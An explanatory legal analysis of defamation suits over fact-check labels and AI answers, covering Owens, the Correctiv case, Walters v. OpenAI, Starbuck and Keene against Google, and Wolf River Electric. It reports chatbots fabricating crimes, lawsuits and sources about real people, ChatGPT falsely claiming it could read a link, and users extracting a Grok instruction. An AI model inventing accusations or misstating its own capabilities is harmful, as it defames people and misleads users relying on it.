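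In *Owens v. Lead Stories, LLC* (2021), the Delaware Superior Court dismissed Owens's whole case. Owens had argued that "Hoax Alert" accused her of lying, quoting a dictionary to show that a hoax is a deliberate deception. The judge compared the phrase to the word "blackmail" in *Greenbelt v. Bresler* (1970), where a local newspaper had reported that people at public meetings called a developer's hard bargaining blackmail. The US Supreme Court thought no reader would take this as an accusation of crime. The Delaware judge found that Lead Stories' readers would likewise see "Hoax Alert" as exaggerated language for a post that contained mistakes.

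The judge asked whether Owens had shown the word "False" to be untrue, rather than calling it an opinion, and concluded from her own exhibits that she had not. Lee had written that countries count these deaths differently, so his criticism of the British method did not show that the American one exaggerated. Her post also named obesity as the country's leading killer, but a tweet of hers inside the same post named heart disease.

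The California and Delaware courts disagree, or at least lean different ways, on whether "false" can be a statement of fact. Delaware's approach is far better for an outlet whose reporting was accurate, because the case would depend on whether the fact-check was right, and the Courier has the original file as evidence.

Owens also sued both fact-checkers for interfering with her business and for unfair competition. She claimed that their articles had made her lose her advertising contract with Facebook and sales of her book, and that they were drawing her audience to their own sites. The judge accepted that a person can sue over interference with a contract even if the other side could end it at any time. But he held that speech protected by the First Amendment cannot be improper interference, and he applied the same limit to unfair competition. He relied on *Blatty v. New York Times*, in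 which California's highest court warned that plaintiffs could otherwise avoid the constitutional rules by renaming their claims. So in the United States, the Courier would gain little by suing over the shop's cancelled advertising under a different legal claim, because it would still have to prove a false statement and the required degree of fault.

Lead Stories lost one argument, that a Delaware court should not hear Owens's case because the company worked from Colorado. The judge ruled that Lead Stories had contracted to supply fact-checks to Facebook and should have foreseen that they would appear on the page of a Delaware company.

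The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in February 2022 for the lower court's reasons, in an order reprinted in the *Owens Appendix* (2022). Owens then asked the US Supreme Court in the *Owens Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2022) to decide whether accusing someone of a "hoax" implies false facts. The US Supreme Court did not take the case.

### The German magazine and the open letter

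In September 2019 the German magazine *Tichys Einblick* published an article whose headline translates as "500 scientists declare: 'There is no climate emergency'". The article quoted and paraphrased an open letter to the UN Secretary-General. Two weeks later Correctiv, a non-profit German newsroom that checked facts for Facebook, rated the article "partly false". Its linked explanation disputed the number of scientists and some of the letter's claims. Facebook users saw the rating whenever they opened or shared the article.

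The magazine asked for an interim injunction under Germany's Act against Unfair Competition, which lets a business stop a competitor from unfairly disparaging or deliberately obstructing it. The law covers only "commercial acts", and one publication's editorial criticism of another normally doesn't count as one.

The Regional Court of Mannheim refused the injunction in November 2019. According to Peukert's *Faktenchecks auf Facebook aus lauterkeitsrechtlicher Sicht* (2020), the court left open whether the Act applied. It saw Correctiv mainly as a non-profit media organisation informing the public and found that the balance of interests favoured Correctiv.

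Peukert, a law professor in Frankfurt, thought the judges had overlooked Facebook's role. Facebook paid for the checks because users and advertisers might leave a network full of false stories, so Correctiv was working for Facebook's commercial benefit, much like a paid reviewer on an online marketplace. The notice also went beyond criticism, since by Facebook's own account a bad rating reduced an article's visibility by more than 80%. In Peukert's view, Facebook also competes with news sites because both want the attention of the same people. He pointed to German rulings that had found a competitive relationship between a spam filter and a website on its blacklist, and between an ad blocker and a news portal funded by advertising.

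On 27 May 2020 the Higher Regional Court of Karlsruhe reversed the Mannheim court's decision and ruled for the magazine. The headline in the law journal GRUR-RR (2020) refers to the "commercial act" of a fact-checker working for Facebook, the point on which the Mannheim court had hesitated.

The magazine won because an ordinary Facebook user who saw "partly false" attached to the article would think that the magazine had reported something falsely. Correctiv's objections were mostly to the letter. *Tichys Einblick* had reported what the letter said, and such a report can be accurate even if the letter is full of mistakes. The court ruled only that this notice, in this form, was unfair, not that fact-checks on Facebook are unlawful in general. Because these were interim proceedings, neither side could appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

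German users may also have a claim against the platform itself. In 2024 a Bavarian appeal court held that a user's contract with Facebook can give them a right to stop it labelling posts "false information" if there is a risk that it will do so again. Repeated labelling creates a presumption of that risk. Anyone who posts on X also has a contract with X, but Grok's replies are not formal labels under the platform's rules, so the argument would have to be extended somewhat to cover them.

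In a more recent German case, a Berlin regional court in March 2026 banned three statements from Correctiv's own reporting on a 2023 meeting near Potsdam, including the claim that participants had discussed deporting two million people. Brussels Signal's *Correctiv's expulsion masterplan claims at AfD Potsdam meeting false, Berlin court says* (2026) reports that the judges classed the statements as false assertions of fact rather than protected opinion. The judgment is open to appeal, and it concerns an investigative report, not a rating. But the court tested individual sentences from a longer, argued text as fact, and the Courier would want a German court to do the same with a chatbot's reply.

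### How an AI verdict would fare

Stossel's fact-checkers were judging an argument, and people can disagree about whether a video blames climate change too little. The broadcast record settles whether MSNBC's pictures of Boston Common were from 2017 or from that Saturday. The California court's reasoning about subjective judgment therefore fits words like "misleading" and "missing context" much better than it fits a date. "Hoax Alert" was protected because readers would recognise it as rhetoric, but "this footage is from 2019 and shows another town" is a factual claim.

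An AI company could argue that its bot only assesses material, as Science Feedback did. But the fact-checkers had explained their reasons, while most Grok replies name no source. A reader given only a date for a video has no evidence to evaluate and will probably assume that the bot found an earlier copy. If it didn't, the reply implies a false fact, and calling it an opinion would not by itself protect the company.

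Stated reasons help defend a chatbot's fact-check only if they are true. ChatGPT wrongly said that the *San Francisco Chronicle*'s photographs of sleeping soldiers were taken in Kabul. Like Science Feedback, which was protected by the facts it disclosed, ChatGPT gave details to support its conclusion, but those details were wrong. Stossel lost partly because he could not identify a false sentence in the fact-checkers' explanation. The *Chronicle* could have identified several in ChatGPT's answer, although it would still have had to show that they were about the newspaper.

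A bare verdict is least likely to meet that requirement. "This video is from 2017" is a statement about a video, and a judge who followed *Stossel* could reject the claim for that reason. MSNBC would have to argue that a commentator can be wrong about forest fires in good faith, while a channel can hardly present eight-year-old pictures as that day's news without being at fault. The argument is reasonable, but no court has yet accepted it for an AI reply. The Courier doesn't need it because the chatbot added that the paper was passing the video off as new. The easiest AI verdict to sue over in the United States is probably a short, unexplained one that also names somebody as the deceiver.

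Doubt about whether the statement concerned Stossel or his video helped the defendants in California. Similar doubt helped the plaintiff in Karlsruhe, where the magazine won because readers would blame it for errors that were in the letter. A chatbot could easily cause the same confusion. If the Courier reports that a councillor blames the hospital flood on sabotage, a reader might tag the bot under the story and ask "is this true?". If the bot replies "No, this is false", it may be right about the sabotage, but people scrolling past will think the Courier got its story wrong.

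The outcome also depends on how much a court assumes people will read. The California judge treated the linked article, two clicks away, as part of what the label meant. The Karlsruhe court asked what an ordinary user would understand from the notice itself. The two approaches differ less for AI replies, which often have no article behind them, so a court using either one would have to judge the meaning almost entirely from the few sentences on the screen.

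The Courier also has an advantage that Stossel and Owens lacked, because it can prove that the verdict was wrong. But it would have difficulty proving damage. Stossel lost views and Owens lost an advertising account because Facebook penalized posts and pages with bad ratings. None of the reports on the Boston, Gaza or London incidents describes X showing a post to fewer people because Grok had questioned its accuracy. Someone suing over an AI verdict would have to show that people read the reply, believed it and acted on it, and a typical Grok reply has few readers.

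An injunction under German unfair competition law would avoid much of this, because the magazine did not have to prove a specific loss or that anyone at Correctiv was at fault. The law may fit an AI company better than it fitted Correctiv. The Karlsruhe court had to treat a non-profit newsroom's editorial work as a commercial act, whereas Google and X run AI fact-checks themselves as part of their businesses. An AI Overview that answers a question about the news also competes for readers with the outlets that reported it.

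The company could still argue that a chatbot answering a user's question is informing that user, not promoting a product, much as the Mannheim court thought Correctiv was mainly informing the public. The Karlsruhe court's decision depended on Correctiv's paid role in Facebook's system, so a court would have to decide the point afresh for a chatbot. Only competitors can bring this kind of claim. A broadcaster, a newspaper or a news agency could try it, and perhaps a freelance photographer who sells pictures to the press. The survivor of the Bondi shooting could not, and neither could Aymeric Caron, the French politician who had shared the photograph from Gaza City.

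## Walters v. OpenAI and the false answer its reader did not believe

The fact-checkers whom Stossel and Owens sued had chosen their own words, but in *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT invented an accusation of embezzlement that nobody at OpenAI had written or read. Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025, in the first reasoned American ruling on defamation by a chatbot. Any AI company sued over a false fact-check would cite the ruling early in its defence, but how much it would help depends largely on who read the fact-check.

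### Ninety minutes in May 2023

Frederick Riehl edits AmmoLand.com, a gun-rights news site, and in 2023 he sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. On 3 May that year the foundation sued Bob Ferguson, then attorney general of Washington state. Riehl had the press release and the complaint. He pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately. Then he opened a new session and gave it only a link to the complaint.

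The version Riehl was using had no internet connection, and it replied that it could not open the link. He entered the link again. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), ChatGPT then apologised and produced a summary about embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer of the foundation. Riehl asked once more whether it could read the document. This time ChatGPT said yes and named Mark Walters as the embezzler.

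Walters is a nationally syndicated radio host who campaigns for gun rights. He had been Riehl's friend for more than a decade and had never been the foundation's treasurer. When Riehl asked for more, ChatGPT wrote him a complete complaint in a case called *Gottlieb v. Walters*, with a case number that belonged to an unrelated lawsuit. Riehl searched the web and found nothing, then called Alan Gottlieb, the head of the foundation and the supposed plaintiff, who told him it was all made up. That took about an hour and a half, the ABA Journal reported, and Riehl never published the accusation. The next day he and Walters entered the same prompts, and ChatGPT did not repeat the accusation.

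Walters sued a month later without first asking OpenAI for a correction. In January 2024 the Gwinnett County Superior Court refused to dismiss the case, but its *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* gives no reasons. After depositions and an expert report, Judge Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, a ruling made without a trial when the evidence leaves a jury nothing to decide. She found that the answer did not state facts about Walters, that OpenAI had been neither negligent nor malicious, and that he had no damages to recover.

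### What the warnings did

The judge held that "a reasonable reader in Riehl's position" could not have taken the answer as "actual facts", according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog. A line under the text box read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Riehl had twice accepted terms of use with a similar warning, and he knew from experience that the program could produce "flat-out fictional" answers. Its replies had also included statements that it could not open the link and that its knowledge ended in September 2021, long before the lawsuit he asked about was filed. The standard allows a reader "time for reflection", Quinn Emanuel notes, which may be why the ninety minutes did not help Walters.

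The refusal to open the link is much better evidence than the disclaimer under the text box. The disclaimer appears with every answer, right or wrong, so it doesn't help readers know which ones to doubt.

OpenAI cited four rulings from outside Georgia in which cautious wording had defeated a claim, to show that warnings count. Walters (2025), in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, replied that the caution in those cases was part of the disputed statement itself. For example, one defendant had predicted that an audit "should prove" fraud. ChatGPT had stated the embezzlement as fact, and the caution appeared only in a standing notice.

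Georgia case law gave Walters some support. Musser, Wang and Karr (2024), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic*, a submission from New York University's law school that backed neither side, cited *Harcrow v. Struhar* (1999). The defendant in that case had denied blaming the plaintiffs for an atrocious act, but the court relied on the plain meaning of the accusation despite the denial. They also borrowed an example from the law professor Eugene Volokh, in which a newspaper that calls a man a child molester is not protected by a front-page notice that it sometimes makes mistakes. They noted that ChatGPT had contradicted its own warning. After telling Riehl that it could not read the document, it told him that it could, and later it called its invention a "genuine legal complaint". Riehl testified that this was why he stopped believing it had no internet access.

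Judge Cason still relied on the warnings. It is hard to tell how much they would matter alone, because she combined them with the refused link and with what Riehl personally knew. If they are enough, almost no one can successfully sue a chatbot's developer over an answer to a user who saw them. A commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, predicted before the ruling that such suits would become "impossible to win".

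This part of the ruling is the hardest to apply to an AI fact-check. The judge reasoned that a user like Riehl would not have believed the answer "without attempting to verify it", and Riehl had the real complaint to check it against. A reader who tags a chatbot under the Harrow Creek Courier's flood video is already trying to verify the video, and the chatbot's reply is the result of that attempt. It isn't obvious how the court would expect that reader to check further, except by going to the hospital in person.

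The red flags in Walters would also be missing. Chatbots that search the web don't tell users that they cannot see the material they are judging. X warns on a help page that Grok makes confident mistakes, but someone scrolling past a reply may never have opened that page, and a screenshot of the reply doesn't include the warning. Musser and colleagues wanted courts to consider how a company promotes its tool as well as what it disclaims, and Elon Musk has told people to use Grok to fact-check any post.

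An AI company could argue that a reasonable X user treats Grok's verdicts as guesses, because regular users have watched it get things wrong, and a court could agree. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects that assumption to become harder to defend as people come to rely on these systems. That seems right when people are using the tool to check whether something is true.

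### Whether Riehl's disbelief mattered

Besides its argument about a hypothetical reasonable reader, OpenAI made a separate one about the actual reader. It cited *Sigmon v. Womack* (1981), a Georgia appeal ruling, for the rule that a statement cannot defame anyone if the people who read it did not take it as fact. According to Goldman's blog, the judge accepted this argument too.

The evidence on whether Riehl believed the answer was more mixed than the result suggests. Walters's brief lists more than forty passages in which Riehl testified that the accusation had seemed plausible. He called the answers "very convincing" and said, "I'm clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point". He consulted his business partner, who agreed that the accusation could be true and suggested calling Gottlieb. OpenAI responded that Riehl knew throughout that the answer misdescribed the document he had asked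 about. It also argued that no reasonable user would have read the answer as describing some other lawsuit, even if Riehl suspected it did.

Courts deciding summary judgment are supposed to view disputed facts in favour of the side opposing it, so there is a decent argument that a jury should have decided what Riehl believed. Walters would still have lost, because the court's finding about a reasonable reader did not depend on Riehl's beliefs.

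The rule would matter much less for a fact-check posted publicly. One reader's disbelief ends a case only if nobody else read the statement, and by OpenAI's own account, no recipient believed the statement in the rulings it relied on. The Courier would need to find people who believed the bot's reply. The reader who copied it into a group of 4,000 repeated it as fact, and the shop that cancelled its advertising may have acted on it. The company would look for replies that corrected the bot, or posts showing that the people who believed it had thought the Courier dishonest for years.

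AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) defends the ruling partly because it leaves the risk with people who repeat a chatbot's claims. If a journalist prints a false accusation from ChatGPT, the victim has a better chance of winning against the newspaper than against OpenAI, so the journalist has a reason to check. That works tolerably well when the person repeating the claim has an editor and a libel budget. On X and in local groups, that person is usually a private individual with neither, and a judgment against a neighbour who pasted a screenshot would not cover the Courier's lost advertising.

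### The expert nobody answered

Walters also had to show that OpenAI was at fault. For negligence, Georgia courts ask how a reasonable publisher in the defendant's position would have acted, and claimants normally need an expert to establish that. Walters had no expert, but OpenAI's expert, Christopher Jules White, reported that every major language model makes errors of this kind and that nobody can predict and prevent them all. White added that checking answers for accuracy as the model produces them is not technically feasible. White also testified that OpenAI "leads the AI industry" in trying to reduce such errors, according to the law firm Benesch.

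Because there was no opposing evidence, the judge found that OpenAI had exercised reasonable care. She relied on its work to reduce errors and on its "robust and recurrent warnings", as quoted in Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*. The warnings were therefore both a reason not to believe the answer and evidence that the company had been careful.

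Walters argued that releasing a program known to make things up was negligent in itself. The judge replied that this would be strict liability, meaning liability however careful the defendant had been, and that under such a rule nobody could operate a language model. Her answer is sound, but it does not address the Courier's narrower argument about dating breaking-news video without a reverse image search. Musser and colleagues also wanted courts to examine specific choices, borrowing from product liability law to judge a developer's design choices before release and from agency law, which covers responsibility for those who act on one's behalf, to judge its supervision afterwards.

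Comparison with the industry helped OpenAI, but it could hurt another defendant. According to Goldman's blog, a company as dominant as OpenAI more or less sets its own standard. xAI may fare worse, because its chatbot Grok called real images AI-generated far more often than its competitors did in tests by Yang and colleagues. Walters offered no evidence of such a gap. A claimant suing xAI might, but their expert would have to run new tests on news footage.

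Walters also faced the higher standard of actual malice, because the judge classed him as a public figure. By his own account, his radio programme drew 1.2 million listeners every quarter of an hour. He argued unsuccessfully that there was no public controversy about embezzlement at the foundation until ChatGPT made one up, and that a defendant cannot invent the controversy that makes its victim a public figure. This should worry a small newspaper, because a court that defined the controversy broadly enough, for example as public trust in the local press, might class the paper as a public figure too.

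To prove actual malice, Walters pointed to what OpenAI knew about ChatGPT in general. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that he probably trusted its answers "the least of anybody on Earth". Walters's lawyer compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who tells a story while admitting that it may be untrue. According to AEI's account, the judge required Walters to show that someone at OpenAI was aware that "the specific challenged output itself" was probably false, but nobody there had known the output existed.

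On that test, the first wrong verdict about a news report will almost never be malicious, but a repeated one might be. Nobody told OpenAI about the Walters answer before the lawsuit, and nobody could make ChatGPT give it again. Grok, by contrast, still gave the wrong date for the Tehran fire after X's head of product had publicly told it to revise the answer. An exchange like that would help MSNBC, which would almost certainly have to prove actual malice, because it would show that a named executive knew about a particular error while the bot was still making it. A court would still have to accept that failing to stop the bot amounts to publishing a known falsehood. OpenAI argued that a claimant must identify individuals in the company who had the guilty knowledge.

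### A claimant without a loss

At his deposition, Walters said he was not claiming to have been harmed, which left only presumed and punitive damages. He had told friends in text messages about the "massive" publicity the case was bringing him.

Georgia law bars punitive damages for libel unless the claimant asked for a correction before suing. Walters argued that a request would have been futile because Riehl already knew the truth and OpenAI could not retract a statement in a finished chat. The court still counted his failure to ask against him. His argument would be even weaker for a reply on X, which the company can delete or publicly correct. A claimant can make the request by email, and doing so also creates the record of notice that Walters lacked.

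On matters of public concern, a plaintiff must prove actual malice to get presumed damages. Walters tried to avoid that rule by citing *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), in which the US Supreme Court treated a false credit report sent to five subscribers as a private matter. He pointed out that the accusation against him had gone to only one person, but the judge still found it to be of public concern. An outlet suing over a fact-check could hardly make this argument, because the fact-check's verdict is public and its subject is the news. The outlet would have to prove a real loss. The Courier is better placed to do that than Walters was if the shopkeeper will testify that the chatbot's reply was the reason for cancelling.

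### How far the ruling reaches

In a footnote, OpenAI also argued that erroneous software output is not a "publication" at all under Georgia law, citing *Murray v. ILG Technologies*, a 2019 federal ruling, but said the judge did not need to decide the point. The argument will presumably come up again when a claimant has a stronger case, and it would be a far greater threat to that claimant than any disclaimer. If a computer's mistake is never a publication, it makes no difference how many people read it or believed it.

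For now the judgment binds no other court. One trial judge issued it, on a record in which the only reader of the false answer had the true document, knew the accused man and easily reached the supposed accuser by phone. Tedone finds the outcome difficult to dispute on those facts and expects the real test to come from claims in which the answer circulated more widely and readers relied on it more heavily. Goldman's blog calls the lawsuit "terrible" and its lessons limited for that reason.

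Walters's lawyer was considering the options after the ruling, the ABA Journal reported. Tedone's review, published in July 2026, mentions no appeal. That same month another trial court, the Delaware Superior Court, allowed a defamation suit against an AI developer to go ahead by denying Google's motion to dismiss in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026).

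## Starbuck, Wolf River Electric and MacIsaac against Google

Several claimants have sued Google over crimes or lawsuits that its AI made up, and they do not all have to prove the same things. Robby Starbuck, an American activist, has to prove actual malice because he is a public figure. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, may only have to prove carelessness. Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler, sued in Ontario, where a claimant does not have to prove fault. No court has yet decided whether Google is liable to any of them, and MacIsaac has withdrawn his claim. MSNBC, whose Boston footage Grok dated to 2017, would be in roughly Starbuck's position. The Harrow Creek Courier, the invented weekly with the flood video, would be closer to Wolf River's.

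### Twenty-two answers about Robby Starbuck

Starbuck is a filmmaker, journalist and campaigner against corporate diversity programmes. He had earlier sued Meta over false statements by its AI, and they settled in August 2025 with an agreement that made him an adviser to the company. His trouble with Google began in December 2023, when he learned that Bard, Google's first chatbot, was linking him to a white supremacist and would argue for his execution if asked. He complained on X, tagging Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, among others, and a Google employee named Carla Sonnenberg contacted him the same day. In February 2024 Google merged Bard into its newer chatbot, Gemini, and Starbuck complained on X again. Two days later Sonnenberg emailed him that she had tried and failed to help, and had resigned.

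Starbuck wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and in October he sued in the Delaware Superior Court. The case rests on 22 answers that Google's AI gave after both letters, between 14 August and 17 October 2025. Nine accused him of sexual misconduct, in some cases against a minor. Four placed him at the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Others said that he had been convicted of violating a restraining order, that he had pleaded guilty over shooting a man in the leg, and that a nonexistent ex-wife had accused him of stalking her. Starbuck says the AI also invented sources. Google does not contend that any of the 22 answers is true.

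He took his audience figure from an AI response stating that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 unique users. He also said that his children and colleagues had received some of these statements, and that two people, whom he did not name, had approached him in 2025 after reading Google's answers. One asked whether the assault allegations were true, and the other seemed to believe he had taken part in the riot.

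### What a motion to dismiss can settle

Google asked the court to dismiss the case before either side had produced evidence, and Judge Adams refused on 24 July 2026. At that stage a Delaware judge must accept the facts in the complaint as true and ask only whether the claimant could possibly win, a lower standard than federal courts apply. Volokh and Bambauer, in *Can AI Libel You?*, call Delaware's rules "unusually permissive". Judge Adams rejected Google's argument that defamation claims should have to meet a stricter standard. She added that she was not expressing agreement with Starbuck's allegations.

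Google also assumed, for this motion only, that an AI's output "can be defamatory". The judge took no position on that question, so Google can still argue that a software error is not a publication at all, an argument OpenAI reserved in Walters. The refusal to dismiss is therefore a weak precedent, though it shows that a public figure with specific complaints on file can survive a motion to dismiss in a friendly state.

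Google argued that Starbuck had not shown publication, because he had not identified who received any of the 22 answers. It also pointed out that he was asking the court to trust the AI's count of its users while alleging that it constantly made things up about him. Judge Adams replied that rejecting the figure of 2.8 million users would mean assuming, in Google's favour, that the AI never told the truth. The judge thought it at least possible that the system tracks its users and had counted them correctly, in which case some of them had probably seen some of the 22 answers.

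The figure is almost useless as evidence. A language model that isn't connected to usage records has no data on how many people received an answer, but it can still produce a seven-digit number, the same way it produced the ex-wife. Google does have usage records, and Starbuck can now ask for them in discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. His lawyer conceded that the two people who approached him will have to be named and questioned, and called that "probably our problem".

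A news outlet would find it easier to prove that people saw a false fact-check on X, where the reply, its view count and the comments underneath are public. An AI Overview disappears when the reader closes the page, so the outlet would need a reader who had saved the page or could testify about it.

Google relied on the Walters ruling, in which a Georgia judge found that neither a reasonable reader nor the actual one would have taken ChatGPT's answer as fact. Judge Adams held that Delaware law does not require a claimant to show that anyone believed the statement. Google may return to this point, because the Delaware case she cited is about whether a reader would understand a statement as defamatory, which is not quite the same as believing it. Judge Adams didn't say that the Georgia judge was wrong about the reasonable reader. She said that his finding followed discovery and that she had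 no record on which to make a similar finding.

Google's argument about disclaimers failed because of the same gap in the record. Google asked the judge to accept the wording of its warnings without evidence, and she declined because nothing showed which warning had appeared to which user. Google will have another chance to make the argument, and Walters will become relevant again if the company can prove that every reader saw a clear warning beside the answer. An outlet's screenshot should therefore include the whole page, since a cropped one can't prove that there was no warning.

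### Whose knowledge counts

To win, Starbuck must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. When the defendant is a company, American courts require the claimant to show that the people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. At a newspaper those people are usually the reporter and the editor. An AI answer has no obvious equivalent, because nobody at the company reads it before the user does.

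Judge Adams acknowledged that there is little case law on this. Google objected that Starbuck had written to its lawyers rather than its engineers, but she would not assume that the legal department had no part in policing the AI's answers, since running such a system is "certainly a team effort". Starbuck will eventually have to name the responsible people and show what they knew.

Starbuck's most promising argument relies on notice. He would have to show that someone responsible for the system learned it was giving users a particular falsehood and could have stopped it but didn't, and that the system then repeated the falsehood. Courts already treat a refusal to retract, or to acknowledge a known error, as circumstantial evidence of malice. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a blog written mostly by law professors, Starbuck's allegation that publication continued after executives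 and lawyers knew might be enough, if he can prove it. Walters had given OpenAI no such notice.

The weak point is the content of the letters, which neither side gave to the court. Judge Adams found it possible that they listed the same 22 statements. The letters predate all 22, so they could have listed them only if the AI had already been giving the same answers earlier in the summer. That could be true of the claim about the Capitol riot, which appeared four times between 15 and 27 August. It is harder to believe of the claim about the shooting, which appeared in October. A complaint about a false rape accusation would not warn a company that its chatbot would later invent a gunshot wound.

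Google also argued that Starbuck's complaint should have explained how the company could have fixed the problem. The judge knew of no rule requiring that in a complaint, but it will matter at trial, because Google did not refuse to stop the errors if it had no way to stop them. Starbuck does not need to show that Google could have prevented every error, only the ones about him. Google could presumably have stopped its products from answering any questions about him, even if that meant losing the accurate answers too.

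Feiner, in *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*, reports that Google blames the answers on misuse of its developer tools. If discovery shows that Starbuck or his supporters extracted most of the 22 answers to see what the AI would invent, hardly anyone was deceived. The Volokh Conspiracy had earlier distinguished people who already know about the false answers and are investigating them from people who might believe them.

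A federal court has now let a similar theory proceed under the stricter federal standard. James Keene, whose account of his undercover work for the FBI became the television series *Black Bird*, says Google's AI Overviews described him in May 2025 as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he complained twice that month and again after 27 June, and Google privately apologised for an "unknown error". In September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin in Illinois let part of the suit proceed, although Keene too must prove actual malice. Google had argued that AI Overviews are starting points for research and carry a disclaimer, but the judge treated whether a disclaimer had appeared at all as a disputed fact.

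Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October, and it looks stronger than Starbuck's on the question of notice. It alleges that an Overview still said he had received a life sentence on 15 June 2026, more than a year after his first complaint, and it names people who saw the same or similar results. The apology, if he can produce it, would show that somebody at Google knew of the error. Some of his newer examples are much weaker. He objects to "drug-dealing kingpin" and to a mention of weapons in a summary of his 1996 sentence, and Google could fairly say that apologizing for one error does not show it knew about these.

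MSNBC could write a better notice than Starbuck or MacIsaac, because a verdict on a clip makes one claim about one file, while a false biography changes with every question. The channel could have sent X the time of the broadcast, the matching pictures from four Boston stations and Grok's exact false sentence, and asked X to stop Grok from repeating it. But Grok started retracting the 2017 date within hours, and prompt correction is evidence against malice. The notice theory suits repeated errors much better, such as Grok's claim that Omar al-Qattaa's photograph from Gaza City showed a child in Yemen, which it repeated the next day after users had objected.

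Users' objections in a thread are probably not enough, however, because they are addressed to the bot and the legal question is what people at the company knew. Judge Adams refused to disregard Starbuck's posts on X even though they concerned Bard, but those posts tagged named executives and led to correspondence with an employee. If an outlet only replies "@grok you are wrong", there may be no record that anyone at the company read it. A letter to the legal department with the answer attached is a much safer first step.

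### The chatbot as a witness against its maker

Starbuck's second argument for malice is that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people whom Google's executives dislike politically. Google replied that manipulative prompts must have produced the admission. Judge Adams would not assume that. She wrote that it was possible the AI can review its own programming and had accurately reported that it was built to defame people like Starbuck. If so, Google had acted deliberately. "Sensational as that theory may be", she would not throw it out before discovery.

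*Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) repeated the judge's adjective and described the situation as a chatbot ratting out its maker. When Starbuck sued in October 2025, the Volokh Conspiracy called the AI's statements "red herrings", arguing that they are neither admissions by Google nor evidence of the facts. That seems right. Unlike a witness who saw a plan being made, a language model has no memory of the meetings in which its developers made their decisions, and if a user keeps asking whether it has a political bias, a confession is a likely continuation of the conversation. Starbuck also weakens his own argument by relying on these statements, because the rest of his case is that the system fabricates accusations, and the statements are an accusation against Google.

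A narrower version of the argument is harder to dismiss, because a chatbot can sometimes repeat its developer's standing instructions correctly. In February 2025, users got Grok to display an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation, and xAI confirmed that the instruction had existed. In such a case, the chatbot's statement is a reason to demand the document that would serve as evidence. If Google had an instruction about Starbuck, it should turn up in discovery. A slant absorbed from training data would not help him unless a person knew that the answers were false.

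The judge also mentioned that Google's AI invents sources as a sign of malice. Courts have treated fabrication as evidence of malice because a reporter who makes up a source knows it. When a model makes one up, that isn't evidence of what the staff knew unless they had already seen it invent sources in answers about the same person.

If a news outlet asks the bot why it called the footage old, the reply would be worth as little as Grok's explanation of the Boston error. Statements by people are much better evidence of motive, which courts count as a circumstantial sign of malice. When AFP asked about the errors after the Bondi shooting, xAI's automatic reply was "Legacy Media Lies", which someone at the company chose. Those words would not prove that anyone knew a particular answer was false, but a jury would probably find them more interesting than Grok's statements about itself.

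### Wolf River Electric and the cancelled contracts

Late in 2024, sales staff at Wolf River Electric noticed that customers were cancelling. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, former customers said they had backed out after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with Minnesota's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued the company. Wolf River sued Google in state court in Ramsey County in March 2025.

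None of the pages linked in Google's summary contained the accusation, according to the complaint quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). OpenAI avoided liability in Walters partly because its expert testified, unopposed, that a company cannot check every answer for truth as the model writes it. Checking whether a linked page mentions a lawsuit against Wolf River is much easier, which matters for negligence because a jury might think that a careful company would do it before putting the claim at the top of a search page. An outlet could make the same argument about a chatbot that dates a video to 2019 and links to a page with a different video.

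The blog considered the case considerably stronger than earlier ones because the company appears not to be a public figure and has evidence of actual losses. But in *Jadwin v. Minneapolis Star & Tribune* (1985), Minnesota's supreme court let private individuals sue for negligence while requiring companies to prove actual malice against media defendants when the subject is of legitimate public interest in the area. To benefit from this rule, Google would have to persuade the court that it counts as a media defendant and that a solar firm's sales methods are such a subject. If the Courier sued in Minnesota, its opponent could easily show public interest, since whether a newspaper fakes footage obviously matters to its town. Dana Reyes, the photographer, could avoid the rule by suing as an individual, provided the reply was also about her.

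Wolf River's evidence of financial loss is far stronger than anything Walters or Starbuck has offered. On 5 March 2025, a customer with a $150,000 contract contacted the company, worried by Google's claims about hidden fees and high-pressure selling. The chief executive explained that the claims were false, but the customer cancelled anyway. This evidence covers each step a court will ask about, because an identifiable person read the answer, believed it or at least feared it might be true, and cancelled a contract of known value because of it.

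The total loss is harder to prove. A letter served with the complaint put the damage at $24.7 million for 2024 alone, and by June 2025 the estimate was $110 million to $210 million. The contracts identified in the complaint total many hundreds of thousands of dollars. Google's experts will presumably ask how many of the other missing customers ever saw the summary, and what else happened to the solar business that year. Wolf River can call more customers as witnesses, but not people who read the summary and never got in touch.

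So far the size of the claim has mainly affected which court will hear the case. Google wanted to move it to federal court, which can hear a dispute between parties from different states if more than $75,000 is at stake. It had 30 days to file from when it could tell that the claim was large enough. Google filed its notice on 9 June, but in January 2026 Judge Jeffrey Bryan ruled that the 30 days had begun with the letter of 14 March. He sent the case back to the Minnesota court, and no later ruling there seems to have been reported by December 2026.

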